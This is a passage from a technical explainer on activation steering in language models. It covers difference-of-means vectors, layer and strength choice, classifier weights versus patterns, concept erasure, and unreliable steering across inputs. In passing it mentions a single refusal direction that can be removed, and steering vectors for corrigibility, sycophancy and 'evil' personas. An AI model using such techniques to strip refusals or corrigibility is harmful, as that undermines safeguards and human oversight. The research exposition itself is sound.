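|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery's seven behaviours | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| Panickssery's seven behaviours | Llama 2 13B Chat | 14–15 of 40 | 35–38% |
| Personas | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 of 32 | 50% |
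| Most personas | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 of 28 | 71% |
| Reasoning habits | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% |
| Reasoning habits | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24–29 of 48 | 50–60% |
| Language, in maths problems | Llama-3.1-8B | most often 5 of 32 | 16% |
| Language, in text comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | most often 10 of 32 | 31% |

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying many and measuring the effect on held-out examples. The persona layers in the table come from such a search, which tested every fourth layer. Venhoff and colleagues estimated the effect of adding the vector with a method that takes less compute and doesn't require generating text. They computed how sensitive the model's next-token probabilities were to a small change in each layer's activation, then took the dot product of that sensitivity with the vector. They ignored high scores in the first layers, where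 the vectors mostly represented particular words.

A vector can be added at a different layer from the one it came from. When Panickssery and colleagues added the layer-13 vector at other layers, it worked even better at some earlier ones, but its effect dropped sharply around layer 17. They suggest that by then the model has already used the relevant information. Vectors from the base version of Llama 2, before its chat training, also steered the chat version, especially between layers 10 and 15.

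Comparing the effects of steering at different layers can be misleading if the size of the added vector also differs between layers. Panickssery and colleagues scaled the vectors for different behaviours to the same length within each layer, but kept the natural differences in length between layers and used the same coefficient throughout. They acknowledge that another coefficient might have favoured a different layer.

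### The coefficient

With an unscaled difference of means, a coefficient of 1 moves the average negative activation exactly to the average positive one. Many researchers rescale their vectors, which makes a coefficient hard to interpret without knowing the usual length of the activations. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports average lengths of about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A vector of length 10 would be 0.6% of the average activation length in the Qwen model, 1.3% in the Gemma model and 29% in the Llama model.

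For this reason, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets the strength as a fraction r of the current activation's own length:

h′ = h + r‖h‖v̂,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and v̂ is the vector rescaled to length 1. If v̂ is at right angles to h, the cosine between the old and the new activation is 1/√(1 + r²). This is 0.995 for r = 0.1, 0.89 for r = 0.5 and 0.71 for r = 1, at which point the vector contributes as much as the original activation.

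The formula uses the activation's length at each token, which can matter as much as the choice of model. In the Qwen model, activation lengths averaged 1,577 over the prompt and about 840 over the text the model generated. An added vector of length 1,000 was therefore 63% of the average length in the prompt and 119% in the generated text.

The same relative strength can have different effects at different layers. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations down into many features. In a two-billion-parameter model, the typical activation length rose from about 75 at layer 22 to about 188 at layer 24, near the output. The coefficients scaled with this length, so the same setting gave a coefficient about 2.5 times as large at layer 24, and the text became incoherent.

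As the coefficient grows, the attribute first becomes stronger, then disappears as the text stops making sense. Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20. Scores for the trait usually peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, while coherence and relevance to the question fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 across their steering trials, compared with about 88 for written instructions. The steering average includes settings that nobody would choose in practice, so it overstates how much a well-chosen coefficient reduces coherence.

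The decline occurs because the model rescales activations before using them. When αv is very large, almost nothing of the original activation remains after rescaling, and the next-token probabilities approach values that don't depend on the prompt. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives this limit for difference-of-means vectors.

The best coefficient also depends on whether the vector is added or subtracted. Izawa and colleagues found that text became incoherent at smaller coefficients when they added vectors for personas such as "evil" than when they subtracted them. They attribute this to the model rarely writing in these personas without steering.

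The effect of a coefficient depends on the layer, so it is safest to search over both. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers stories between calm and storm, tested eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers, for a total of 224 settings. A probe measured how stormy the text was, and a language model rated its coherence. High strengths in the middle layers gave the strongest control but also made the text less coherent. The study kept eight settings with an average coherence of 3.5, compared with 4.91 for passages from Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*.

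### Where to add the vector

Contrastive activation addition adds the vector at every token after the user's prompt, including each token the model generates. This keeps the steering constant throughout a long answer, but the disturbance to the model accumulates. Panickssery and colleagues note that this accumulation limits how large the coefficient can be, and suggest steering fewer tokens.

Kirtane and Huang tried steering four different sets of tokens within the prompt. The model answered 64.8% of questions correctly when they steered only the English examples, 63.9% when they steered only the question, 63.7% when they steered the whole prompt, and 63.2% when they steered only the token after the examples, compared with 61.0% without steering. The 65.9% reported above comes from choosing the best set for each language on separate validation questions.

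Another option is to weaken the steering as the answer goes on. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that steering maths answers with a constant coefficient along a sparse-autoencoder direction could make the model repeat a single word. Xie therefore multiplied the coefficient by 1/(1 + ωt)ᵏ at the t-th generated token, where ω and k control how fast it falls. The coefficient started in the hundreds and dropped to about 1 after eight or nine tokens, and this brief steering was enough to start the model reasoning step by step. Xie also describes rescaling each steered activation to its original length, so that only its direction changes.

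Adding a vector with constant strength suits attributes that should hold throughout the answer. Added this way, Xie's difference-of-means vector for lower-case text produced correct output in 95.6% of cases without any instruction, compared with 80.0% for a written instruction alone.

Some methods add vectors to individual attention heads instead of the residual stream. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own contribution. Inference-time intervention, the other method from 2023 that averaged over many examples, adds vectors only to heads whose activations predict whether a statement is true. For personas, Izawa and colleagues computed a difference of means for each head and found that three heads in a single layer contributed most of the persona vector at that layer. Adding the vectors to just these heads produced the personas with less loss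 of coherence than adding a vector to the residual stream. Their explanation is that the residual stream also contains the output of all earlier layers, so adding a vector there strengthens unrelated information too.

### Adding a vector and removing a component

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, so the same coefficient can be too small for one input and too large for another.

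An alternative is to remove the activation's component along v:

h′ = h − [(h · v) / (v · v)] v.

Afterwards, the dot product of h′ with v is zero for every input, which erases any differences between inputs along v. This operation has no coefficient to choose, but it can only remove the attribute. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction of this kind.

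The four activations from the mean-centring example show how the two operations differ. Subtracting v = (2, 0) moves the positive example (5, 3) to (3, 3), among the negatives. It also moves the negative example (1, 1) to (−1, 1), farther from the positives than any negative example was. Removing the component along v moves (5, 3) to (0, 3) and (1, 1) to (0, 1). Both now have a first entry of 0, whereas the negative examples' first entries average 2.

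Zero is therefore not the same as the absence of the attribute, because the shared offset usually has a component along v as well. We can correct for this by setting the component to its average in the negative set:

h′ = h − [((h − m) · v) / (v · v)] v,

where m is the negative mean, (2, 2). This moves (5, 3) to (2, 3) and (1, 1) to (2, 1). Adding αv afterwards then gives every input the same amount of the attribute along v, however much it had to begin with.

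## Why add the difference of means and not a classifier's weights

A researcher with a positive and a negative set could also train a linear probe on them and steer with its weights. The probe has one weight for each entry of the activation, so its weights form a vector of the right size to add. Probes are often better than the difference of means at telling the two sets apart. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two standard ways to train a linear classifier, were the most accurate at sorting true statements from false ones, while the difference of means reached reasonable accuracy. But steering is meant to turn a member of one set into a typical member of the other, and the direction that best separates the sets generally doesn't do that.

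### Fisher's discriminant

The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out the best separating direction in 1936. Let v be the difference of means and Σ the within-class covariance, which we take to be the same for both sets. Fisher's discriminant is the direction w along which the gap between the two average scores is largest relative to the spread of scores within each set. It maximises

(w · v)² / (wᵀΣw).

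At the maximum, Σw is a multiple of v, so up to scaling

w = Σ⁻¹v.

With unlimited data, logistic regression finds the same direction, as Marks and Tegmark prove in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023).

Suppose activations have two entries, v = (1, 0), and Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Then w = (2.78, −2.22). The second entry has the same average in both sets, yet the classifier gives it a large negative weight.

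The additive model explains why. Suppose smiling adds (1, 0), each unit of brightness in the photograph adds (1, 1), and brightness has a variance of 0.8. Adding independent noise with variance 0.2 to each entry gives the covariance above. The first entry depends on both the smile and brightness, while the second depends on brightness but not the smile. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first therefore removes most of the brightness. The gap between the average scores is still 1, but the standard deviation within each set falls from 1 to 0.6. If the scores in both sets follow bell curves and the sets are equally large, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%.

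Adding this direction to a face has an unwanted effect, because

(1, −0.8) = 1.8 × (1, 0) − 0.8 × (1, 1).

For each unit of smile it adds, the classifier's direction also removes 0.44 units of brightness, or half a standard deviation. The difference of means adds the smile without changing the brightness.

The two directions coincide if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that representations vary equally in every direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) shows that they also stay close if the variances are not too unequal after regularisation, which adds a constant γ to each diagonal entry of Σ. In the example, the regularised direction is proportional to (1, −0.8/(1 + γ)). This is (1, −0.4) for γ = 1 and (1, −0.08) for γ = 9, so strong regularisation brings the classifier's direction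 close to the difference of means. Small sets of examples make some regularisation unavoidable, because a covariance matrix for 4,096 entries has no inverse if we estimate it from 200 examples.

*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without regularisation favour features that fail under intervention. One test uses prompts about people with known birth years. The researchers take the part of the activation along the probe's direction from a prompt about one person, put it into the activation from a prompt about another, and check whether Llama-2-7B's predicted decade of birth changes to match.

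### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers face the same problem when they interpret a classifier trained on recordings from many sensors. In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues distinguished a filter, which is a set of weights that extracts a signal from the measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in them. A sensor that records none of the signal can still get a large weight in the filter, because it records noise that other sensors share. Brightness is like that sensor in the example above.

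Multiplying a filter by the covariance gives the pattern. Here Σ × (2.78, −2.22) = (1, 0), which is the difference of means. A probe predicts the label from the activation, and a pattern does the reverse. When the label goes from 0 to 1, the least-squares prediction of each activation entry rises by exactly the difference between that entry's two class averages. The directions that Erogullari and colleagues fitted in image classifiers were proportional to the difference of means, so they were patterns.

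Steering aims to change the activation as the attribute would change it, so it needs a pattern rather than a classifier's weights. Yao and colleagues drew this distinction between a displacement and a vector used for scoring.

### Inference-time intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, compared the two kinds of vector directly. They wanted LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, to give more truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They trained a probe on each attention head to distinguish true answers from false ones. The best head's probe was 83.3% accurate, while many others did no better than chance. They then steered only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, replacing each head's activation h with

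h + ασθ

at every generated token. Here θ is the steering direction, rescaled to length 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it.

The table compares several choices of θ, each with its own best α. The combined score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness, so a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". The last column shows how far steering shifted the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text.

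| Direction | α | Combined score | Truthful | Shift in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

Adding the difference of means raised the combined score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe weights, but it also shifted the model's other predictions more than four times as much. The factor σ may account for part of this. A classifier's weights tend to point in directions where activations vary little, so σ tends to be smaller for them. In the smile example, σ is 1 along the difference of means and 0.47 along the classifier's direction, so the same α moves the activation about twice as far along the difference of means. The difference of means achieved more at its best setting, but the experiment doesn't show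 that it achieves more for the same amount of disturbance.

The method uses the probes to choose which heads to steer and the averages to choose what to add. Restricting the steering to selected heads mattered, since steering all of them gave a combined score of only 35.4%. The method also raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. On LLaMA-7B itself, in a separate comparison using 5% of the questions, steering scored 43.5%, below the 49.5% reached by putting worked examples in the prompt. Using both together gave 51.4%.

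The vectors partly transferred to other tests. Without further tuning, they raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark used simpler material, such as statements that a city is in a certain country or that one number is larger than another. They trained on one kind of statement and steered on another, statements about what Spanish words mean. Each prompt contained two statements marked TRUE or FALSE and a third for Llama 2 to judge. They added the vector at the end of the third statement to make the model treat a false statement as true, or subtracted it to make the model treat a true statement as false.

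A score of 0 in the table means steering had no effect. A score of 1 means steering made the model label false statements true as confidently as it labelled true ones, or the reverse. Each cell gives the result for logistic regression, then for the difference of means.

| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
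| Cities | 0.13, 0.77 | 0.19, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.58 | 0.99, 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33, 0.85 | 0.52, 0.97 | 0.61, 0.81 | 1.00, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.71 | 0.27, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.67 | 0.96, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.26 | 0.13, 0.53 | 0.54, 0.66 | 1.02, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.70 | 0.08, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.68 | 0.46, 0.27 |

The difference of means has a higher score than the classifier's weights in 17 of the 20 comparisons, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate as classifiers on the Spanish statements. The advantage is much larger in the 13B model. Averaged over the four training sets of true and false statements, the score there is 0.72 for the difference of means and 0.24 for the classifier's weights, compared with about 0.83 and 0.79 in the 70B model. The three exceptions are all in the 70B model, when steering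 from true to false.

The experiment also gave the two directions different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same score, on that vector's own probe, as the average true statement. For the difference of means, this gives v itself. For a classifier whose weights have a cosine of c with v, it gives a vector c times as long as v. In the smile example c is 0.78, but in thousands of dimensions it can be much smaller. Some of the difference of means' advantage in the 13B model may therefore come from its greater length. Testing both directions at several matched lengths would show whether it does.

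*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) intervened differently, by reflecting each activation through a plane perpendicular to the probe's direction. The difference of means again affected the output most, though the effects in the middle layers were fairly small.

To classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, Marks and Tegmark scored activations with Σ⁻¹v, which is Fisher's discriminant. For other kinds of statements, they used v alone, since the covariance in the training data may not apply there.

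### Classifier directions in image generators

InterFaceGAN seems to be a counterexample, because it edits faces successfully with directions from a classifier. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), which introduced the method, assumes that a flat boundary in the latent space separates faces with an attribute from faces without it. According to *UnGANable* (2022), a linear support vector machine finds this boundary. The editing direction n is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, and adding αn to a latent vector moves the face across it.

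This should work in the generator's original latent space, where the latent vectors come from a standard normal distribution and their overall covariance is the identity matrix I. If a share p of them produce smiling faces, the average within-class covariance Σ is I − p(1 − p)vvᵀ. Σv is then a multiple of v, and so is Σ⁻¹v. Fisher's discriminant therefore has the same direction as the difference of means, and a support vector machine should find a similar one. The argument doesn't cover StyleGAN's intermediate latent space, where the covariance can take any form. InterFaceGAN therefore shows that a classifier's direction can edit images well, but it doesn't show that this direction edits them better than the difference of means.

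InterFaceGAN also has a way to deal with correlated attributes. If n₁ is the direction for one attribute and n₂ the direction for another, the edit uses

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂.

The dot product of this vector with n₂ is zero, so adding it leaves the classifier's score for the second attribute unchanged. To preserve several attributes, the method subtracts n₁'s projection onto the space spanned by their directions.

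This correction can weaken the vector's effect on the first score. If n₁ · n₂ = 0.5, adding the corrected vector before rescaling raises that score by 0.75 instead of 1. If the dot product is near 1, almost nothing of the vector remains. *InterFaceGAN* (2020) acknowledges that projection can hardly separate attributes that share a subspace, but considers this rare in high-dimensional spaces. The correction also needs a classifier for each attribute to be preserved, so it can't preserve an attribute that nobody has labelled.

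### When we don't know what the network reads

Later in 2023, Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gave a theoretical explanation for Marks and Tegmark's results. Suppose the rest of the network reads the attribute from an activation h through a linear score, β · h plus a constant. We don't know β and assume only that this score predicts our labels better than a constant guess, under a convex loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct label. The usual classification losses meet these conditions.

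Under this assumption, β · v must be positive. If it weren't, the average score in the positive set would be no higher than in the negative set. Because the loss is convex, replacing every score with the average for its set can't increase the expected loss. Replacing both averages with the overall average can't increase it either, since this raises the positive scores and lowers the negative ones, or leaves them unchanged. The result is a constant guess that does at least as well as β, which contradicts the assumption.

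Adding v therefore raises the score for every β that fits the assumption. Belrose also proves the converse, that any β with β · v > 0 can fit the assumption after rescaling and with the right choice of constant. If a vector u points even slightly away from v, some such β has a negative dot product with u, so adding u would lower the score. No other direction therefore works for every β, which makes the difference of means the best choice in the worst case.

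In the smile example, β = (1, 2) separates the two sets with only about 57% accuracy. Adding v = (1, 0) raises β's score by 1, but adding the classifier's direction (1, −0.8) lowers it by 0.6, so a network that uses β to detect the smile would detect less of it.

The guarantee covers the sign of the change but not its size, since β · v can be arbitrarily close to zero. It assumes a linear score, although later layers are nonlinear. It also applies only to the target score, not to side effects.

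If we knew β, the most efficient vector of a given length would point along β itself. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (Urquía-Calderón, Kato and colleagues, 2026) measures something close to it in ShellFlow, a network that generates particle collisions like those recorded at the Large Hadron Collider. The paper computes how small changes in the activations affect the combined mass of a pair of muons, then uses these gradients to build a vector that affects muon pairs from the Z boson as much as possible and other pairs as little as possible. Steering with this vector could move the boson's mass in the simulated data to values between about 80 and 105 GeV (the true value is 91), while most of the remaining mass spectrum barely changed. The peak at the boson's mass did become broader. Using this method for honesty or sycophancy would first require a numerical measure that can be differentiated, as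 mass can.

### Erasing an attribute

*LEACE* (2023), which is about removing an attribute from activations, proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if both classes have the same mean. If the means are equal, the averaging argument above shows that no linear classifier can do better, because replacing each score with its class average gives every example the same score. If the means differ, a classifier can beat the best constant guess by adding a small weight along v, which reduces the usual cross-entropy loss.

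Deleting the best classifier's direction is therefore not enough. In the smile example, after removing each activation's component along (1, −0.8), the two means still differ by (0.39, 0.49). A new classifier trained on what remains would be about 59% accurate.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no attribute, its formula reduces to

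h′ = h − [w · (h − m) / (w · v)] v,

where w = Σ⁻¹v and m is the overall mean. The formula uses both vectors from this section. The filter w measures how much of the attribute is present, and the pattern v is what the formula subtracts. Using v for both purposes, as in ordinary removal of a component, also equalises the means but changes more. In the smile example with equal sets, the average squared change is 1.25 with v alone and 0.61 with LEACE. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, prove that the two methods agree if the activations have a mean of zero and the identity matrix as their covariance.

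Making the class means equal doesn't remove all the information about class. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank the classes. For instance, if every positive example scores 0, while 90% of negative examples score −1 and the rest score 9, both classes average 0, but a random positive example outranks a random negative one 90% of the time.

The smallest erasing change is even simpler if the label of every input is known. A later post from EleutherAI shows that, when the classes are equally common, this change adds half of v to each negative example and subtracts half of v from each positive one. EleutherAI warns that this can make the attribute easier for a nonlinear network to detect, because the change depends on the label.

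### The smallest change that steers

Steering usually aims to move one class towards the other, not to make them indistinguishable. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) derives the affine function (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) that gives the negative examples the same mean as the positive ones with the smallest average squared change. This function adds v to each negative example and leaves the positive ones unchanged.

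To match the means, the displacements of the negative examples must average v. The average squared length of a set of displacements is at least the squared length of their average, and the two are equal only if all the displacements are the same. The average squared length is therefore smallest when every negative example moves by v. The proof also holds for functions that aren't affine.

The theorem does not cover adding a vector to every input, as contrastive activation addition does, because this also moves inputs that already have the attribute. Singh and colleagues steered only activations that seemed to belong to the source class. To reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Large, for example, they checked whether each activation was closer to the toxic mean or the non-toxic one.

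They also derived a function that matches the covariances of the two classes as well as their means, which usually had a stronger effect. Matching only the means reduced the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 16%, and matching both reduced it to 9%. The text also became less natural, with perplexity rising from 24.7 to 28.0 with matched means and to 30.7 with both matched. In another test, a classifier predicted professions from Llama 2's representations of short biographies. The gap in correct predictions between men and women fell from 0.143 to 0.139 with matched means and to 0.085 with both matched. In a test on dialect and sentiment, the two methods worked about equally well.

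These results show a limit of any difference of means. If an attribute changes how much activations vary but not their average, v is zero even though the two classes differ. Pham and colleagues try to capture such differences by mapping activations into a larger space with a random nonlinear function and taking the difference of means there.

### Switching one concept for another

Gaintseva and colleagues extend the LEACE approach to replacing one concept with another, such as a horse with a motorcycle. A common method reverses the activation's component along a difference-of-means vector, but this also replaces the second concept with the first, so a prompt for a motorcycle may produce a horse. Their method uses a filter, as LEACE does, to measure how much of the first concept is present. It then multiplies that amount by the difference between two vectors, one for each concept, and adds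 the result to the activation. Each of the two vectors is proportional to a difference of means.

*MidSteer* tests its own method, the simple reversal, and a switching version of LEACE on the image generator SDXL. All three turned horses into motorcycles about equally well. On prompts that already asked for a motorcycle, the score for motorcycles fell from 70.7 to 52.9 with the simple reversal and to 53.3 with the LEACE version, but stayed at 70.7 with *MidSteer*.

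Researchers tried to replace toxicity with helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat. At the highest reported strength, MidSteer reduced the toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and preserved unrelated concepts. The simple reversal left toxicity at 0.380 and reduced the score for unrelated concepts from 8.46 to 3.11. MidSteer's advantage was less clear when the researchers switched violence to peace in SDXL. It removed more of the violence, but at the same strength the reversal scored slightly higher for peace and changed the pictures less.

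These experiments reverse a component instead of adding a difference of means, so they don't test ordinary addition. The filter also needs more data than a difference of means. The experiments used 1,000 examples for the vectors but 50,000 for the covariance.

### The first principal component

Some researchers steer with a principal component instead of an average. They take the difference between the activations in each matched pair and find the direction along which these differences are largest or vary most. Urquía-Calderón and colleagues trace this method to 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues. If the calculation first subtracts the average difference, v, only the variation around v remains.

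Without that subtraction, the result depends on how v compares with the noise. If the differences have mean v and covariance Γ, the method returns the main direction of

vvᵀ + Γ.

Suppose v = (1, 0) and the differences vary independently in the two entries, with variances of 0.2 and 0.5. Adding each entry's squared mean to its variance gives totals of 1.2 and 0.5, so the principal component is (1, 0), along v. If the second variance is 4 instead, the totals are 1.2 and 4, and the component becomes (0, 1), at right angles to v. The average difference is still (1, 0), because this kind of noise makes the average less precise but doesn't rotate it systematically. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher must use the labels to choose it.

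### Confounded labels

All these theorems concern the contrast that the labels define. If the labels track something besides the intended attribute, so does v, by the confounder formula. Belrose's assumption allows for noisy or mistaken labels, but adding v still raises every linear score that predicts the labels better than a constant guess, including scores for confounders. In White's photographs, 75% of smiling people and 23% of the others had open mouths. A linear score that detects open mouths would therefore help predict smiling, so adding the unbalanced smile vector is guaranteed to raise that score.

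Marks and Tegmark's last training set shows the same problem in a language model. It contained only text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word, with no true or false statements. Its difference of means still shifted the 13B model's judgements of truth, with scores of 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95 among the Spanish test statements in the 70B model, which may explain part of the effect. A high score in this test therefore doesn't prove that a vector represents truth.

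Training on statements together with their negations can break such links, because a false negation, such as "Paris is not in France", often ends in a likely word. Adding negated city statements improved the difference of means in both models. Combining "larger than" with "smaller than" reduced its effect in the 13B model, and Marks and Tegmark could not explain why.

A classifier's weights can be less confounded than the difference of means. Suppose smiling affects only the first entry of the activation and an open mouth only the second. With White's counts, v = (1, 0.52). The second entry varies within each set because some people in both have open mouths, so Fisher's discriminant gives it less weight. If the other noise has a variance of 0.01 in each entry, the classifier's direction is about (1, 0.03), and adding it hardly opens the mouth. With a noise variance of 0.2, the direction is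 about (1, 0.27). The classifier's direction is less confounded here only because the two attributes affect separate entries. In the earlier example, smiling and brightness shared an entry, and the same weighting made the classifier's direction worse.

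## Why some language-model vectors miss the intended attribute

A difference-of-means vector can miss its attribute for two reasons. First, the contrast may be confounded. If the two sets of examples also differ in answer letters, prompt format, style, length or a trait that tends to accompany the attribute, the vector includes those differences too. Better-chosen examples can fix this. Second, the attribute may be inconsistent, meaning that different inputs need different displacements and no single vector suits them all. Such an attribute needs several vectors, or one that depends on the input.

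Averaging can cancel part of an attribute when the differences between pairs are inconsistent. Suppose half the pairs differ by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3). The average is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with each kind of difference. Adding this vector moves every input partly in the right direction, but it is only about a third as long as the displacement each input needs, and it leaves out the larger component.

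Suppose 70% of inputs need a change of +1 in some entry and 30% need −1. The mean is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, and adding it moves the 30% the wrong way. If the effect on the output is proportional to the movement in the needed direction, the average effect is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = +0.16, so a test that reports only the average would count this vector as a success. Raising the coefficient to 2.5 gives the 70% the +1 they need, but it also moves the 30% by +1 when they need −1.

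### The spread of effects across inputs

Early work on steering language models mostly reported averages over many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input separately. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about an assistant's personality and behaviour. They used 40% of each dataset to compute the vector, 10% to choose the layer and 50% for testing. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat at layer 13 and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at layer 21.

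Their measure uses logits, the raw scores a model gives to tokens before converting them into probabilities. They took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. Raising this difference by 1 multiplies the odds of the first answer by about 2.7. They recorded the difference at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope steerability. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, because adding the vector makes the answer that shows the behaviour less likely.

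Steerability varied widely across inputs in every dataset. In the corrigibility dataset, which steered well, the inputs clustered around one value, though with a large spread. In less steerable datasets, such as the one on myopic reward, the inputs often formed two clusters, and in some datasets one cluster was negative. In several datasets, close to 50% of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning the vector moved them the wrong way. The separate clusters suggest that the vectors had strong effects in opposite directions. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also move about half the inputs the wrong way, but if its effects were weak, the inputs should form a single cluster near zero.

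Much of a vector's success depends on the behaviour it targets or on how the questions present that behaviour. When Tan and colleagues repeated the layer search on the worst datasets, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so a badly chosen layer doesn't explain the poor results. The choice of model also matters less than one might expect. The datasets ranked similarly by steerability in Llama and Qwen, with a rank correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order. Steerability also correlated highly with that of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

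Tan and colleagues also tested whether the vectors still work when the prompt changes. They added an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied a vector computed without that instruction. Vectors that had steered well mostly still did (the rank correlation across datasets was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen), but the average effect was smaller. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a limitation, because people mostly want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't already show.

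All these results concern the choice between two answer tokens. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy vector lowered the probability of the letter for the sycophantic answer but made written answers more sycophantic. Steering may therefore still have the intended effect in free text on an input that is anti-steerable by this measure.

### Answer letters after counterbalancing

Counterbalancing makes A the answer that shows the behaviour in half the questions and B in the other half, which is meant to keep the answer letter out of the vector. Tan and colleagues did this, and also counterbalanced "Yes" and "No" in questions with those answers.

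The letter assigned to each answer still affected how well the vector worked. In the corrigibility dataset, it worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was B, while in a dataset about a model's awareness of itself, it worked better when that answer was A. Most datasets with "Yes" and "No" answers were easier to steer towards "Yes". Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It differs from a model's ordinary preference for one letter, which is present without steering and so doesn't affect the slope.

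Such a bias can make a vector look reliable on average when it isn't. Suppose a vector raises the logit difference by 0.5 because of the behaviour, and also favours B over A by 1 regardless of which answer shows the behaviour. The total effect is +1.5 when B shows the behaviour and −0.5 when A does. The average is still +0.5, but half of the inputs are anti-steerable. In some datasets, the choice of letter and of "Yes" or "No" explained a large share of the variation between inputs, but in others most of the variation had no known cause.

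One possible reason counterbalancing fails is that the letter and the behaviour interact. Suppose the two texts in a pair differ by 3 units towards B when B shows the behaviour, but by only 2 units towards A when A does. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the average difference still includes (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5 units towards B. The later layers could also respond differently to the same vector when the letters are swapped.

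Counterbalancing takes almost no extra work, since it only requires shuffling the answers. Tan and colleagues used it throughout, so their results show how much bias remains but not how much counterbalancing removed.

### The prompt format in the vector

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tried to obtain better vectors by changing the prompts. They used the same model and 36 question sets as in Braun's test of sampling error, with 500 test questions for each vector. They had three ways to create the contrast:

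- adding the answer letter at the end of the prompt
- adding an instruction to show the behaviour or to avoid it
- adding five worked examples that show the behaviour or avoid it

Using these alone and in every combination gives seven formats. The test prompts were the same for all of them.

Every format raised the average logit difference, and none was clearly the best. With each format, about a third of inputs overall moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% in individual datasets. Braun's thesis, which extends this work, reports that in the six most steerable datasets, between 9.5% and 22.5% of inputs moved the wrong way, depending on the format. In the six least steerable datasets, the share was around half, and some formats lowered the average logit difference.

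Although the formats worked about equally well, they gave very different vectors. For the same questions and behaviour, the cosine between vectors from two formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Sampling error can't explain this, because Braun and colleagues found that vectors from the same format had cosines above 0.99 when each used at least 200 pairs. The format must therefore contribute a good deal to the vectors.

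We can estimate the size of the shared component if we assume that the two vectors have equal length and that the rest of each is at right angles to everything in the other. The cosine then equals the squared length of the shared component divided by the squared length of either vector. With a cosine of 0.07, the shared component is √0.07, or about 26%, as long as the whole vector. The part that represents the behaviour can be at most this shared component, since anything found in only one format doesn't represent the behaviour in general.

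The vectors differ partly because some prompts end with the answer letter, so the activation is recorded after the model has processed an answer rather than just before it produces one. Vectors from two formats that included the letter were often more similar, and the three formats that combined it with instructions, examples or both gave vectors with cosines of 0.61 to 0.86 with each other.

Mostly the same datasets were easy to steer with each format, with correlations between formats often above 0.8. The effects on individual inputs were much less consistent. With the format that had only worked examples, these effects correlated negatively with those for many other formats. An input can therefore be anti-steerable with one vector for a behaviour and steerable with another, so the cause isn't always in the input.

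### Splitting a vector into components

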